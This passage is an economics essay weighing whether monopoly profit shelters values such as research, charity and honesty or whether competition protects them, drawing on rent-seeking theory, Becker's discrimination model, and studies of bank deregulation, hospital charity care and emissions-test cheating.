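Alchian and Kessel tested only one of their predictions, using data on where Jewish and other graduates of Harvard Business School worked. The result fitted their theory of prejudice. They published no comparable test for charity or science. Martin Bronfenbrenner, another commentator, found the theory so plausible that he would have doubted a test that contradicted it, but he wished they had run more tests.

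### Bell Labs

The most impressive evidence that monopoly profit shelters other values comes from industrial research. Alexander gives two examples that he thinks Thiel left out. AT&T, the American telephone company, started Bell Labs, which helped to invent the transistor, the laser, information theory and the Unix operating system. Xerox, the photocopier company, started the research centre PARC, which helped to invent the personal computer, laser printing and the graphical interface of windows and icons. He describes both as monopolistic companies with more money than they knew what to do with.

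Bell Labs fits Alchian and Kessel's theory better than it fits Thiel's. AT&T was a regulated telephone monopoly, and Thiel excludes government-backed firms from his definition of monopoly. If regulators accept research as a cost of telephone service, such a company gives up little by paying for science. Customers then pay for the research through their bills, whether or not they would have chosen to.

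Alchian and Kessel thought that a junior executive at AT&T was under more pressure to conform than a speculator on a grain exchange, whose profits do not depend on anyone liking him. Protection from competition could therefore support unusual research but also make life harder for people who don't conform.

A list of famous inventions is weak evidence about monopolies in general. Bell Labs and PARC are well known because they succeeded, and the list leaves out monopolists that never built a laboratory. It also doesn't show what competing telephone companies would have invented, or what customers would have done with lower bills. These laboratories do show that a sheltered firm can produce a great deal of basic research, which the argument from arithmetic alone could not establish.

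### Less harm because of fewer sales

A monopolist may reduce harm to outsiders, without caring about them, by producing less. Suppose producing each crate of eggs washes enough manure into a river to do £2 of damage. With free entry, the island's farms produce 50 crates a week and do £100 of damage. The lone farmer produces 25 and does £50 of damage, although her method is no cleaner. Half as many hens also live in crowded sheds.

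Economists have a saying that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend. The usual reason is that when a company restricts its sales of oil to raise the price, it leaves more oil in the ground.

Less output is not always better, however. A crate of eggs is worth producing if somebody will pay at least £12 for it, which covers the farmer's cost and the damage. Forty crates meet that condition, so free entry produces 10 too many and the monopoly 15 too few. If the damage were £8 a crate, only 10 crates would be worth producing, and even the monopolist would produce too many. She would produce exactly the right amount if the damage were £5. *Market Structure and Externalities*, O'Reilly's microeconomics textbook, gives the general result that competition always produces too much of a harmful externality, while a market without competition may produce too much or too little.

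Monopoly also complicates the usual remedy. A tax of £2 a crate would raise the competitive price to £12 and bring sales down to the right level of 40. The same tax on the lone farmer would raise her price to £16 and cut her sales from 25 to 20, further below the right level. The American economist James Buchanan made this point in 1969.

The benefit to the river also depends on what the islanders eat instead of the missing eggs. If they switch to pork from a dirtier farm, the damage may grow. Some goods, such as vaccines, also help people who don't buy them, so restricting their sale makes those people worse off. The argument covers only harms that rise with output, and it doesn't show that monopoly protects honesty.

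### Room to be patient

Some worthwhile projects lose money for years before they pay. In Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack*, Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve eyes only in three steps. Each part of the eye increases the food an animal needs by 1 per cent, and none works until all three are in place. Under intense competition, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none, so eyes never evolve. When competition is weaker, some animals with one part survive long enough to have descendants with the other two.

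A scientist whose university reviews her every year faces the same problem. After a year, a colleague who works on fashionable topics has five forgettable papers, while she is halfway through the first stage of a project that might lead to a major discovery. If the university keeps whoever has published more, she has to give up the project.

Alexander thinks the best results come from a balance of competition and slack. Without competition, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread.

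His example is better evidence that monopoly profit protects patience than that it protects kindness. The animal with a complete eye outcompetes all the others, so a patient enough investor would fund the early stages. But patience would not make the humane egg farm more profitable than its rivals. Basic science falls between the two, because a discovery may be enormously valuable and still earn most of its money for people other than the investor.

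He gives another example that is more closely related to safety. The planet's animals can grow a shield against solar flares, which come very rarely and kill every unshielded animal. Shielded animals need 1 per cent more food, so between flares the unshielded animals take over. Weaker competition would slow this loss, but a shield that brings no advantage until the next flare will still tend to disappear. A rule that every animal must keep its shield would save them, but they have nobody to make one.

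People can make such rules for the organisations they run. Universities compete for reputation, and each can give its researchers tenure, a job that is very hard to lose. If tenure leads to better research, universities that offer it should do well, and others should copy them. Researchers would then have slack even though their employers had none. Alexander admits that this is optimistic, since habit and politics also shape universities.

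Alchian and Kessel give a less flattering explanation of tenure. They argue that secure jobs keep relations between managers and staff pleasant, and that in an institution without owners nobody loses profit by granting them. They predicted that tenure would be rarer in private educational institutions than in non-profit and state ones. If profit-seeking colleges avoid tenure even when they compete on research, that would support their explanation and suggest that tenure is more a perk for staff than an aid to research.

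*Studies On Slack* also criticises established monopolies. Alexander supposes that Boeing had a monopoly on passenger planes and used it to sell shoddy ones at high prices. A newcomer could make a fortune by selling better planes, but would first have to spend years without revenue while building a giant factory. Boeing could also cut its prices when the factory was half finished. Most newcomers would run out of money, though someone as rich as Jeff Bezos might succeed. The monopolist's freedom here depends on nobody else having enough slack to challenge it.

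Temporary shelter looks better in his account of the car industry, which he offers as his own understanding and invites readers to correct. After the Second World War, Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars, which gave firms like Toyota time to develop more efficient ways of building cars. American tariffs were low enough for Japanese cars to reach American buyers, and American manufacturers eventually had to improve. The protection worked because it gave the Japanese firms time to develop, and they then had to compete with strong firms abroad.

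### Cars, restaurants and the cost of imperfection

In *Imperfect Competition*, Zvi describes a farmers' market that shelters its cheese-makers without any monopoly. His other examples show that imperfect competition can also protect bad behaviour.

Shelter from competition does not help a salesman be honest if his manager leaves him no room to give up a sale. The US market for new cars fails nearly every condition for perfect competition. A few manufacturers make very different models, buyers struggle to compare them, and the law requires most sales to go through a physical dealership. Car salesmen are still notorious for hiding information and lying, and many customers knowingly overpay by hundreds or thousands of dollars to end the haggling. Zvi has never bought a car and says his account may be unfair. He thinks most salesmen stop short of the worst they could do, out of conscience or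 concern for their reputation, and that the worst behaviour comes from bosses who set monthly targets.

Restaurants show how other values can use up profit. Zvi has heard that hardly anyone makes money from them, largely because so many people open one for love of the work. The resulting competition leaves each owner with less to spend on the cooking he cares about. But Zvi also notices that the best restaurants could charge much more than they do. He describes the business as less harsh than Thiel does, and the two seem to be looking at different parts of it.

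Brendan Long, who had objected to the sweatshop example, argued in the comments that Zvi was mistaking monopoly rent for value. He wrote that if farmers had to sell food for what it would cost their customers to grow it, people would still eat, and incomes would be more equal. He added that the world escaped sweatshops by producing things more efficiently, without reducing competition. Zvi replied that inefficiency is normally bad for a market but can make room for things a fully efficient market would eliminate.

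On the island, a humane monopoly costs the islanders about £199 a week compared with free entry and ordinary eggs at £10, through higher prices and eggs they no longer buy. If every farm used the humane method and anyone could enter, eggs would be £11 and the islanders would lose £47.50 a week. They could therefore treat the hens well for about a quarter of the cost if they willingly paid the extra or passed a law requiring it. Zvi's reply matters most if they would do neither.

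### The contest for the monopoly

This assumes the farmer got her monopoly for nothing. People often spend heavily to get one, and that spending can use up the profit that was supposed to pay for everything else.

In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, a reprint of his 1967 article, Tullock (2008) starts by noting that economists disapproved of monopolies and tariffs even though their studies kept finding that these did very little harm. According to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, Arnold Harberger had put the loss from monopoly in the United States in the 1950s at about 0.1 per cent of national output. The usual measure counted only the loss from sales that the higher price prevents, which on the island comes to £62.50 a week. It left out the extra £125 that the remaining customers pay, because the farmer gains what they lose.

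Tullock compared monopoly profit to theft. A thief also gains what his victim loses, but he puts time and tools into stealing, and households spend money on locks. Firms likewise spend money trying to win monopoly profits, which economists call rent-seeking.

*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) works out how much firms might spend to win a monopoly. If anyone can compete for it, firms will keep spending until they no longer expect to gain. Suppose ten firms each have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each will spend up to $100,000 trying to get it, and together they will spend the whole million.

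Posner argued that if a firm spent the full value of a monopoly to get it, any further increase in its costs could put it in danger of bankruptcy. This challenges a common assumption in discussions of large firms' social responsibility, that a firm with monopoly power can afford higher costs.

If the island's council awards the egg monopoly to the applicant who lobbies best, a farmer who was sure of winning might borrow the full £130,000 to lobby. At 5 per cent interest she would owe £125 a week, her entire monopoly profit, and could not afford the humane method. If she were one of ten applicants with equal chances, she would borrow only £13,000, and if she won, she could easily afford the humane method after paying £12.50 a week in interest. The nine losers would together have spent £117,000 for nothing. The winner therefore has slack only because she was lucky, and the island as a whole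 has gained none.

Someone who buys the monopoly from its first owner is in much the same position as the certain winner, because the price already includes the expected profit. George Stigler had noted that firms' accounts often value their assets this way. Founders, for whom Thiel was writing, are more likely to have rent left to spend.

A firm can also spend the rent after winning it. Posner averaged several estimates and found that American regulators had raised air fares about 66 per cent above the competitive level. Yet the airlines earned only a normal return, because they competed for passengers by improving service until their costs caught up with their fares. Passengers valued the better service, but at less than it cost to provide. Like Thiel's chefs, the airlines had very little slack despite their high prices.

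Posner called his estimates crude, and they depend on how open the contest is. If only one firm could have won the monopoly, or a firm gained it by accident, that firm may keep most of the rent. Competition for a patent can also produce something useful, since much of the spending goes into inventing things.

Posner's discussion of television licences shows how hard it is to keep monopoly rent for other purposes. The American regulator held hearings and gave each licence to the applicant who seemed most likely to serve the public interest, so applicants spent large sums trying to persuade it. Posner saw a case for auctioning the licences, which would send that money to the public instead. But a station that had paid the full value of its licence would have no more to spend on serious news than one in a competitive market. The auction proceeds would support serious news only if the government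 spent them on it.

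## The case that competition protects values and monopoly endangers them

Defenders of competition think most monopolists have spent all their rent on winning the monopoly. Such monopolists have nothing left for other values, and their customers still have nowhere else to go. Some defenders claim only that competition does less moral damage than its critics suppose. Others claim that it protects values, because people can leave a firm that treats them badly, owners lose money by acting on their prejudices, and no firm is strong enough to rewrite the law.

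### "Someone else will"

Suppose a patient who isn't ill asks a doctor for a sick note. The doctor disapproves but knows a colleague down the road will sign one. If she refuses, she will lose the patient and won't prevent the false note. Arms exporters reason in much the same way, and some farmers argue that if they took their animals out of cages, shops would import cheaper meat from worse farms.

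Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) call this the replacement logic in *The Morality of Markets*. It applies to sellers who care about something besides profit and who judge their conduct by its results. It also requires customers who prefer the bad conduct. They may prefer it because the harm falls on someone else, such as the patient's employer, or because they want something now that they will regret later, such as an addictive painkiller. The seller may also have misled them.

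Critics of markets conclude that such sellers behave worse as competition grows. Dewatripont and Tirole disagree. In their model each seller chooses a price p and a level of ethical conduct a. Customers who dislike her scruples treat them as an addition of φ(a) to the price. Each unit costs her c(a) to produce and does W(a) of good to society, and α is the weight she gives to that good relative to her own profit. She chooses the level of a at which

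αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

where the dash marks the change in each quantity when she behaves slightly more ethically. The left side is what a little more ethical conduct is worth to her on each unit she sells. The right side is what it costs her, in production and in the discount she must offer to keep her customers. Neither side depends on how many rivals she has, so a monopolist and a competitor with the same values and the same kind of customers behave equally well.

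To see why, suppose each doctor in a town sees 100 patients a week, each visit costs £30 to provide, and patients would pay £1 more to see a doctor who signs whatever they ask for. The table shows what a doctor loses by refusing while her colleagues carry on as before.

| Competition | Fee | Patients lost | Profit on each visit | Weekly cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | £50 | 5 | £20 | £100 |
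| Strong | £34 | 25 | £4 | £100 |
| Strong, fee fixed by law | £50 | 25 | £20 | £500 |

When competition is strong she loses five times as many patients, but competition also lowers fees, so each patient is worth only a fifth as much to her. She loses £100 either way, which is also what it would cost her to keep all her patients by charging £1 less. Alchian and Kessel had reached a similar conclusion about owners' tastes in general when they set aside limits on profit. Dewatripont and Tirole find that the conclusion also holds for colluding firms, which charge more but treat the public no better.

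In the last row, doctors cannot change their fees. They can compete for patients only by signing more notes, so stronger competition makes them behave worse. A higher fixed fee makes each patient more valuable, which adds to the temptation to sign. Governments fix prices for taxis, notaries and some doctors, and the owners of apps and franchises sometimes do the same for people who work through them. When prices are fixed and customers want ethical conduct, competition improves conduct instead. If the law set the price of eggs and shoppers cared about hens, farms would compete by giving the hens more room.

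### The unusually scrupulous seller

The result also fails for a seller who is much more ethical than her rivals. Suppose one doctor refuses to write any false notes, and patients will pay £6 more a visit for a more obliging doctor. When her colleagues charge £50, she can charge £44 and keep her patients. If competition brings their fee down to £31, she has to charge £25 to keep them, which is less than the visit costs her.

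Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers prefer bad conduct and competition is intense, even a more ethical seller behaves almost like the least ethical firm in the market. So does a non-profit organisation, because it already charges no more than its costs and cannot offer a discount. A single profit-seeking entrant is enough to lower ethical standards in a market of non-profits. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Arnould and colleagues, which found that as non-profit hospitals faced more competition from profit-seeking ones, financial results mattered more in how the non-profits paid and replaced their managers.

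The humane egg farmer is in a similar position, although her problem is higher costs rather than a disapproving customer. She fails because her neighbours do not share her concern for hens, and the result that competition is harmless mostly assumes there are no such differences. Dewatripont and Tirole acknowledge this in advising competition authorities that they can safely promote competition as long as firms do not differ greatly in greed.

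Firms face some ethical pressure even under intense competition, because investors, like the press operators, may accept less money from a firm whose conduct they approve of. Dewatripont and Tirole would therefore rather make firms' conduct visible to workers, investors and customers than weaken competition. They also suggest keeping non-profits and profit-seeking firms out of the same market.

They assume that a seller gives ethics the same weight at any income, whereas Shleifer assumes that an owner spends less on ethics when her income falls. When the town's fee drops from £50 to £34, a doctor's weekly profit drops from £2,000 to £400. On their account she is as willing as before to give up £100 for honesty, which is hard to believe if she has a mortgage to pay. If the effect of income is large, which the algebra cannot establish, competition can damage the conduct of profitable firms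 too.

Their result also depends on the seller caring about consequences. Some doctors object to the act itself, and feel as bad about signing ten false notes as about signing a thousand. If competition brings such a doctor more patients, she has more to gain from dishonesty but feels no more guilt, so her conduct gets worse. Conduct improves if new doctors arrive and divide the same patients, because each doctor then has less to gain.

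The result also doesn't cover the total amount of harm. Lower prices usually mean more sales, so society can end up with more pollution even if every firm is as clean as before. Whether that matters depends on what customers would otherwise do. A household that cannot afford electricity might use less energy or might burn wood, and competition among power companies does more good in the second case.

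### Which misconduct survives where

Financial scandals have occurred in markets with many firms and in markets with few. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) contrasts two British examples. Salespeople mis-sold payment protection insurance, which is meant to cover a borrower's repayments, in a market with 6,619 active firms in 2008. Between 7 and 18 banks set LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worldwide, which also became the subject of a scandal.

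He explains the pattern by distinguishing mass markets from niche markets. In a mass market, a firm that loses customers to a newcomer cuts its price to win them back. In a niche market, it raises the price for the loyal customers who remain. For example, hundreds of American banks issued credit cards, yet they still charged interest well above their own cost of borrowing.

The other distinction, from psychology, is between dilemmas that make people reason about consequences and dilemmas that provoke an immediate emotional reaction, which is strong even if the offence is small. Thanassoulis guesses that mis-selling is the reasoned kind and money laundering the emotional kind, though he calls the question open.

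| | Reasoned dilemma | Emotional dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mass market | Competition increases misconduct | Honest with many small firms or in a concentrated market; an oligopoly can go either way |
| Niche market | Competition reduces misconduct | Honest with many small firms; dishonest in a concentrated market; an oligopoly can go either way |

In reasoned dilemmas, the effect of competition depends on how much a firm would lose if it were caught cheating. In a mass market, competition lowers the profit on each sale, so the threat of losing future profit deters firms less. In a niche market, competition raises the profit on each sale, so the same threat deters them more. In emotional dilemmas, a firm cheats only if the gain is large enough to overcome a fixed amount of disgust. A small firm among many gains too little for that, so the fiercest competition produces the least cheating.

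Thanassoulis finds that in mass markets with reasoned dilemmas, customers can lose more from extra misconduct than they gain from lower prices and more choice. This result is more specific than either side's general claim, but less robust, because it depends on how customers' tastes vary. Customers lose overall if their valuations follow a uniform distribution and gain if they follow a normal one, and a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart in practice.

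He suggests professional training, which teaches people to react instinctively when a rule is broken. He would extend it from financial advisers to mortgage sellers, who work in crowded mass markets, but not to credit card sellers. He thinks training could do harm in an oligopoly, because it might make widespread misconduct possible where it was not before.

### Leaving

So far the customers have mostly preferred the worse firm. When they want better treatment, competition gives them somewhere to go.

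The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a dissatisfied customer can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. If enough customers leave, managers lose revenue and have to find out why. A monopolist's customers can only complain, and the monopolist may ignore them.

But Hirschman also described the "lazy monopoly", which a little competition makes worse. His example was the Nigerian railways. Firms that needed reliable transport sent their goods by lorry, and the government covered the railways' losses, so the managers lost their most demanding customers but hardly felt the drop in revenue. Losing customers improves a firm's conduct only if the firm needs their money, and those who leave may be the people who would have complained most effectively. When several firms are equally bad, customers may just move from one to another,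 and each firm picks up the customers that the others have annoyed.

Michael Spence, in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), explained how a monopolist can neglect its customers' wishes even when it studies them closely. Suppose the only egg farmer on the island could stamp each egg with its laying date for 3p a crate. The stamp is worth 8p a crate to her average customer but only 1p to the shop that is about to stop buying eggs, so she would lose that shop if she raised her price by more than 1p. She sells 25 crates a week, so a 1p rise would bring in 25p while the stamps would cost her 75p, although they are worth £2 to her customers as a group.

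Suppose an improvement costs k and is worth m to the marginal customer and v to the average one. The monopolist makes the improvement when m is greater than k, but her customers as a group would want it whenever v is greater than k. She therefore provides too little quality when the people who care most about it are the least likely to stop buying, and too much when the marginal customer cares more than the average one.

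With free entry, a second farmer could sell stamped eggs for 3p more to customers who want them. (Some AI researchers have made a related argument about users who can choose among competing models.) The lone farmer could also sell both kinds, so a monopoly does not always mean a single product. But she has little reason to, because most customers who want stamps already buy her eggs.

Facebook's news feed may be an example. The digital-rights group EFF notes that some users prefer to see posts in the order their friends wrote them, while Facebook arranges the feed to keep people looking at advertisements. Facebook loses little by disappointing these users if they stay anyway.

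The writer Cory Doctorow calls the gradual decline of online platforms "enshittification". In his account, a platform first treats its users well to attract them. Once they cannot easily leave, its owners worsen the service to benefit advertisers and sellers. Once the advertisers and sellers cannot easily leave either, the owners keep most of the gains for themselves. Users may be stuck even when they have plenty of other sites to choose from, because leaving a social network also means leaving their friends behind. Being able to leave easily therefore protects users more than having many firms in the market.

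Apple's treatment of Beeper Mini shows how a company can make leaving harder. Apple encrypted messages between iPhones but not ordinary texts to other phones, which it showed in green bubbles. Beeper Mini let people with other phones exchange encrypted messages with iPhone owners, until Apple stopped the app from working. EFF argues that Apple chose monopoly over security, because the green bubbles gave people a reason to buy iPhones. Apple said the app's methods put its users at risk. Even if Apple was right, it had not secured those conversations itself, so its own customers had less privacy when they wrote to friends with other phones.

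Apple has strong competitors in the phone market, so this is a case of market power rather than monopoly. Exit is also open only to customers. The friend with another phone lost privacy too, but she could not punish Apple by leaving.

Her problem is the main weakness of the argument. In 2016 and 2017, according to the competition-law writers Makris and Lubinski, Facebook's algorithms played a pivotal role in an ethnic-cleansing campaign in Myanmar by spreading posts that incited violence against the Rohingya minority. Deleting its accounts would not have made a Rohingya family any safer. The people who could have hurt Facebook by leaving were those reading the posts, and many of them presumably liked what they read. A choice of ten social networks might have let some users find a better-run one, but it could also have given people who wanted to incite violence a network with no rules.

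Competition likewise helps the people downstream of the hinge factory only if enough customers know what the factory does and care on their behalf. Even then, avoiding a company can be difficult. EFF points out that someone who stops shopping at Amazon because of how it treats its workers still helps fund it by using Netflix or reading the *Guardian*, since both pay for Amazon's computing services.

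Customers and investors who do care may achieve more by staying than by leaving. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared boycotts and share sales with shareholder votes, using a model in which people are about as altruistic as they appear in experiments. Boycotts and share sales changed firms too little, and voting produced better results for society.

### Paying for prejudice

The case for sheltering firms from competition depends on their owners wanting something admirable, but many owners have wanted to keep out women, black people or people whose politics they disliked.

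Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition makes discrimination expensive for employers. Black (1999) summarises the theory in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*. An employer with what Becker called a taste for discrimination gives up profit to employ the people he likes. In a perfectly competitive market, employers without that taste have lower costs and eventually drive him out. Where competition is weak, he can keep discriminating indefinitely.

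Suppose women work the hinge presses as well as men do, but earn less because many employers refuse to hire them. An owner who hires only men adds 50p to the cost of each hinge. With ninety-nine unprejudiced rivals, he earns £5,000 a year less than each of them and eventually has to hire women or close. If he is the only hinge-maker, his prejudice costs him £237,500 a year even after he adjusts his price, but he still earns over £1 million more than a normal return.

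These figures are much the same as those for the owner who fits safety guards, because guards also add 50p to each hinge. Competition therefore removes costly prejudice and costly charity by the same mechanism, unless the charity attracts customers or workers. If firms are sheltered from competition to protect their charity, some of them will use that protection to act on prejudice instead.

Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), applied similar reasoning to political dissent. He held that competitive capitalism is necessary, though not sufficient, for political freedom because it disperses power. One of his examples is Dalton Trumbo, a screenwriter whom the Hollywood studios had blacklisted as a suspected Communist, and who won an Oscar for *The Brave One* under the name Robert Rich. Blacklisted writers sold scripts under other names because some producers cared more about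 a good script than about the writer's politics. Friedman contrasted this with a socialist state, where dissenters would have to depend on the government for work.

The blacklist only partly supports the case for competition. The studios were private competitors that had agreed not to hire these writers. Competition did undermine the agreement, but that took more than a decade, during which the writers worked in secret, often for less money. The studios also feared boycotts by filmgoers, and a producer interested only in profit would enforce a blacklist if his customers insisted on one.

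Becker saw the same limit in his theory. According to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination*, he expected discrimination by customers to last longer than discrimination by owners. If diners avoid a restaurant with black waiters, a profit-seeking owner has a reason to hire white waiters, and more competition strengthens that reason.

Competition between employers can also equalise pay without ending segregation. As unprejudiced owners hire women, women's wages rise. Once those wages match men's, an owner who hires only men loses nothing by it and can stay in business.

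### The evidence from banks

Economists had an unusual chance to test Becker's theory in American banking, because state laws had sheltered many banks from competition. Ashenfelter and Hannan (1986), whose results Black reports, compared local banking markets in New Jersey and Pennsylvania and found that banks in more concentrated markets employed a smaller share of women. But concentrated markets may differ from others in other ways too, so a comparison at a single time cannot show that weak competition was the cause.

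*The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) uses a better test. Until the 1970s, only twelve states let banks open branches freely statewide. The others lifted their restrictions at different times over the next twenty-five years. Black and Strahan could therefore compare bank employees' wages before and after each state's change, while allowing for trends in banking nationwide and in other industries in the same state.

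Men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent after deregulation, and women's by only 3 per cent. The share of women in managerial jobs rose by about 4 percentage points, a tenth of its average level. The share of each state's workers employed in banking did not fall significantly, so a general drop in demand for bank staff does not seem to explain the results. Black and Strahan conclude that sheltered banks had shared their rents with employees and given men more than women.

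If a woman had earned £70 for every £100 that a man earned, deregulation would have left her with £67.90 and him with £88. Her pay would have risen from 70 to about 77 per cent of his, but she would have earned slightly less than before. So deregulation removed both a prejudice and some generosity to staff. Part of the benefit went to the banks' customers. Other researchers found that borrowers paid lower interest after deregulation and savers received more.

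Black describes a related study of manufacturing that she wrote with Elizabeth Brainerd. They compared concentrated industries, where the four largest firms had at least 40 per cent of sales, with more competitive ones as imports grew between 1977 and 1994. When the import share rose by 10 percentage points, the part of the gender pay gap not explained by education, age and race narrowed by about 6.6 per cent in the concentrated industries relative to the competitive ones. But trade as a whole lowered women's relative wages, and the fall in discrimination made up for only part of this.

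The racial pay gap offers a stricter test of Becker's theory, because competition should narrow it only where employers are prejudiced. In *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov (2014) looked beyond banking, because deregulating banks made it easier to borrow to start a business of any kind, and more people did. To measure prejudice, the researchers compared the number of marriages between black and white people in each state in 1970 with the number expected from the couples' age and education and the state's population.

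New firms multiplied in both more and less prejudiced states, but black men's wages rose relative to white men's only in the more prejudiced ones, where deregulation removed about a third of the original wage gap within five years. The result held when Levine and colleagues compared black and white men in the same industry and occupation. A general improvement in the economy does not easily explain this result, because it should also have helped black workers in the less prejudiced states.

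Marriage rates are a rough measure of employers' attitudes, and their correlation with surveys of white people's racial views was only between 0.31 and 0.36. The new firms also competed for workers, so some of the gain may have come from black workers leaving for better-paid jobs rather than from prejudiced firms closing. Either way, competition raised black workers' pay without anyone's attitudes having to change.

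*The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (Fraser Institute, 2023) recounts Becker's observation that monopolies discriminated against black people more than competitive firms did, which Alchian and Kessel attributed to limits on profit. The bank studies suggest that barriers to entry can matter too. But these banks were also heavily regulated in other ways, so the studies do not rule out Alchian and Kessel's explanation.

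### Changing the rules

People who live downstream of a factory can neither leave it nor refuse to buy from it, so they depend on the law for protection. A monopolist that can weaken the law threatens them.

Suppose Parliament considers a bill that would require guards on every press. The lone hinge-maker would lose £237,500 a year, so she would be willing to spend almost that much each year to stop it. If she had ninety-nine rivals, each would face the same extra cost, and the price would rise from £10 to £10.50. Sales would fall from a million hinges to 900,000, so about ten of the hundred factories would eventually close, but the rest would still earn a normal return. They would have much less reason to fight the bill and no rent to spend on fighting it. Each would also be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others.

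Makris and Lubinski trace the worry about private power to Adam Smith and to the ordoliberals, a German school of economists and lawyers. After the collapse of the Weimar Republic, the ordoliberals argued that concentrated economic power could let private interests capture public institutions. They saw competition law as protecting democracy as well as consumers.

Makris and Lubinski argue that large technology companies now have other kinds of political power. They lobby against stricter competition law, as older monopolies did, but they can also reach voters directly and decide what those voters see. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of Uber cars, Uber named a new feature in its app after him and let passengers use it to send their objections to city officials with one tap. In early 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped recommending political posts to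 most users unless they asked for them, which affected how easily candidates could reach the public.

These cases show that dominant firms can get their way, but not how often they do. Uber had competitors, and the passengers who objected may well have been sincere. New York did limit the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018.

Small firms can be politically powerful too. American car dealers are mostly local businesses, yet the law protects them from manufacturers that want to sell directly to drivers. Trade associations help keep dealers from leaving the lobbying to others, and every district has dealers who can write to their representative. Competition may also make corruption worse in some trades, as Shleifer argued about bribes that reduce a firm's taxes. And journalists and regulators can watch one large company more easily than a hundred small ones.

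A dominant firm may also favour stricter rules. If the bill also required safety inspections costing each factory £100,000 a year, they would add 20p to the cost of each hinge for the lone hinge-maker, but £10 for a newcomer making 10,000 hinges a year. She might lobby for the bill because it would keep newcomers out. It would protect her workers' fingers but deprive her customers of their best chance of a cheaper hinge.

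## What studies of firms and experiments show

Researchers can check two claims from the arguments so far against the behaviour of real firms. The first is that firms facing more competition do less of whatever costs them money. The second is that firms with slack spend it on things other people value. The first can be true without the second, because a firm with slack may choose not to be generous.

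### Charity care in hospitals

American hospitals charge most of their patients and treat some of them free. *Hospital Competition and Charity Care* (Garmon, 2006) reports that charity care made up 64 per cent of the medical care that uninsured Americans received between 1996 and 2000. Hospitals have traditionally covered the cost with profits on insured patients, an arrangement Mas calls a complex system of cross-subsidies in *The Effect of Managed Care on Hospitals' Provision of Charity Care*.

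Suppose a hospital makes $200 on each of 10,000 insured patients and spends $2,000 on each uninsured one. It can treat 1,000 uninsured patients and break even. If insurers bargain its profit down to $150 per insured patient, it can treat only 750.

California gave insurers this kind of bargaining power in 1983, when it let them choose which hospitals to contract with. Jonathan Gruber's *The Effect of Competitive Pressure on Charity* (1994) compared changes in charity care in markets with many competing hospitals, where insurers could play one off against another, with changes in more concentrated markets. Charity care fell more where there was more competition. But as Garmon points out, Gruber did not report whether hospitals in competitive markets ended up giving less than those in concentrated markets or still gave more, but by a smaller margin. Mann and colleagues (1995), also using Californian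 data, found a faster fall in competitive markets too, but one of their tables suggests that hospitals there still gave more.

Garmon, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, looked at mergers instead. In 2000 and 2001, 37 hospitals in Florida and Texas joined or left hospital chains, which changed how much competition they and their neighbours faced. He compared free care and unpaid bills in 1999 and 2002 at 120 private hospitals in Florida and 114 in Texas. He measured competition with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares, calculated separately for patients from each postcode and with each level of illness. Four equal hospitals give an index of 0.25. If two of them merge, it rises to 0.375. A hospital with no competitors scores 1. The average in both states was about 0.4.

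None of his 32 sets of estimates supported the idea that hospitals use market power to pay for charity care. Among for-profit hospitals in Texas, charity care fell as concentration rose. Texas hospitals that faced less competition also charged uninsured patients more. A 10 per cent rise in the index was associated with prices 37 to 44 per cent higher at non-profit hospitals and 46 to 54 per cent higher at for-profit ones. These increases look implausibly large, and the index barely changed at many hospitals, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

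The finding of no effect on charity care is also less certain than it sounds. Garmon's theory implies that market power is most likely to help the poor at non-profit hospitals that want to treat more people but can barely cover their costs, because a hospital with a comfortable profit could have been more generous before the merger. For Florida's non-profits, the usual margin of error around one of his main estimates runs from an 11 per cent fall in charity care to a 26 per cent rise when the index goes up by a tenth, so the estimate does not rule out cross-subsidies.

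Gruber and Garmon may both be right. The Californian hospitals had been giving away some of the money they lost, so they gave less. The merged hospitals gained money, but there is no sign that they gave it away. If so, charity falls more when a charitable hospital loses slack than it rises when an ordinary hospital gains it.

### Emissions tests in New York

Honesty can cost a firm money because the customer would rather have a lie, as with the doctor and her sick notes, whereas charity care costs a hospital money because the patient cannot pay. Garages that test exhaust emissions in New York State are in a similar position to the doctor. The state sets the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing their cars.

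The test fee is small compared with the repair business that may follow. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, and garages typically keep about half of this after their direct costs. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. One way to cheat is to erase the fault codes in the car's computer just before the test.

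Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one and compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage, area and year. Each extra facility nearby raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Because 93 per cent of cars pass anyway, this is more than one in every hundred of the cars that would otherwise fail. The average facility had 1.6 others within 0.2 miles. If each had the same effect, competition within that distance would account for roughly 40,000 extra passes over the four years.

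Busy districts might have better-kept cars, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Looser rules for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 made erasing the codes a more reliable way to cheat on those cars than on later ones. An extra neighbour raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 points and had practically no effect on the newer ones. Better upkeep would not easily explain why the effect nearly disappears at exactly the model year when the rules tightened.

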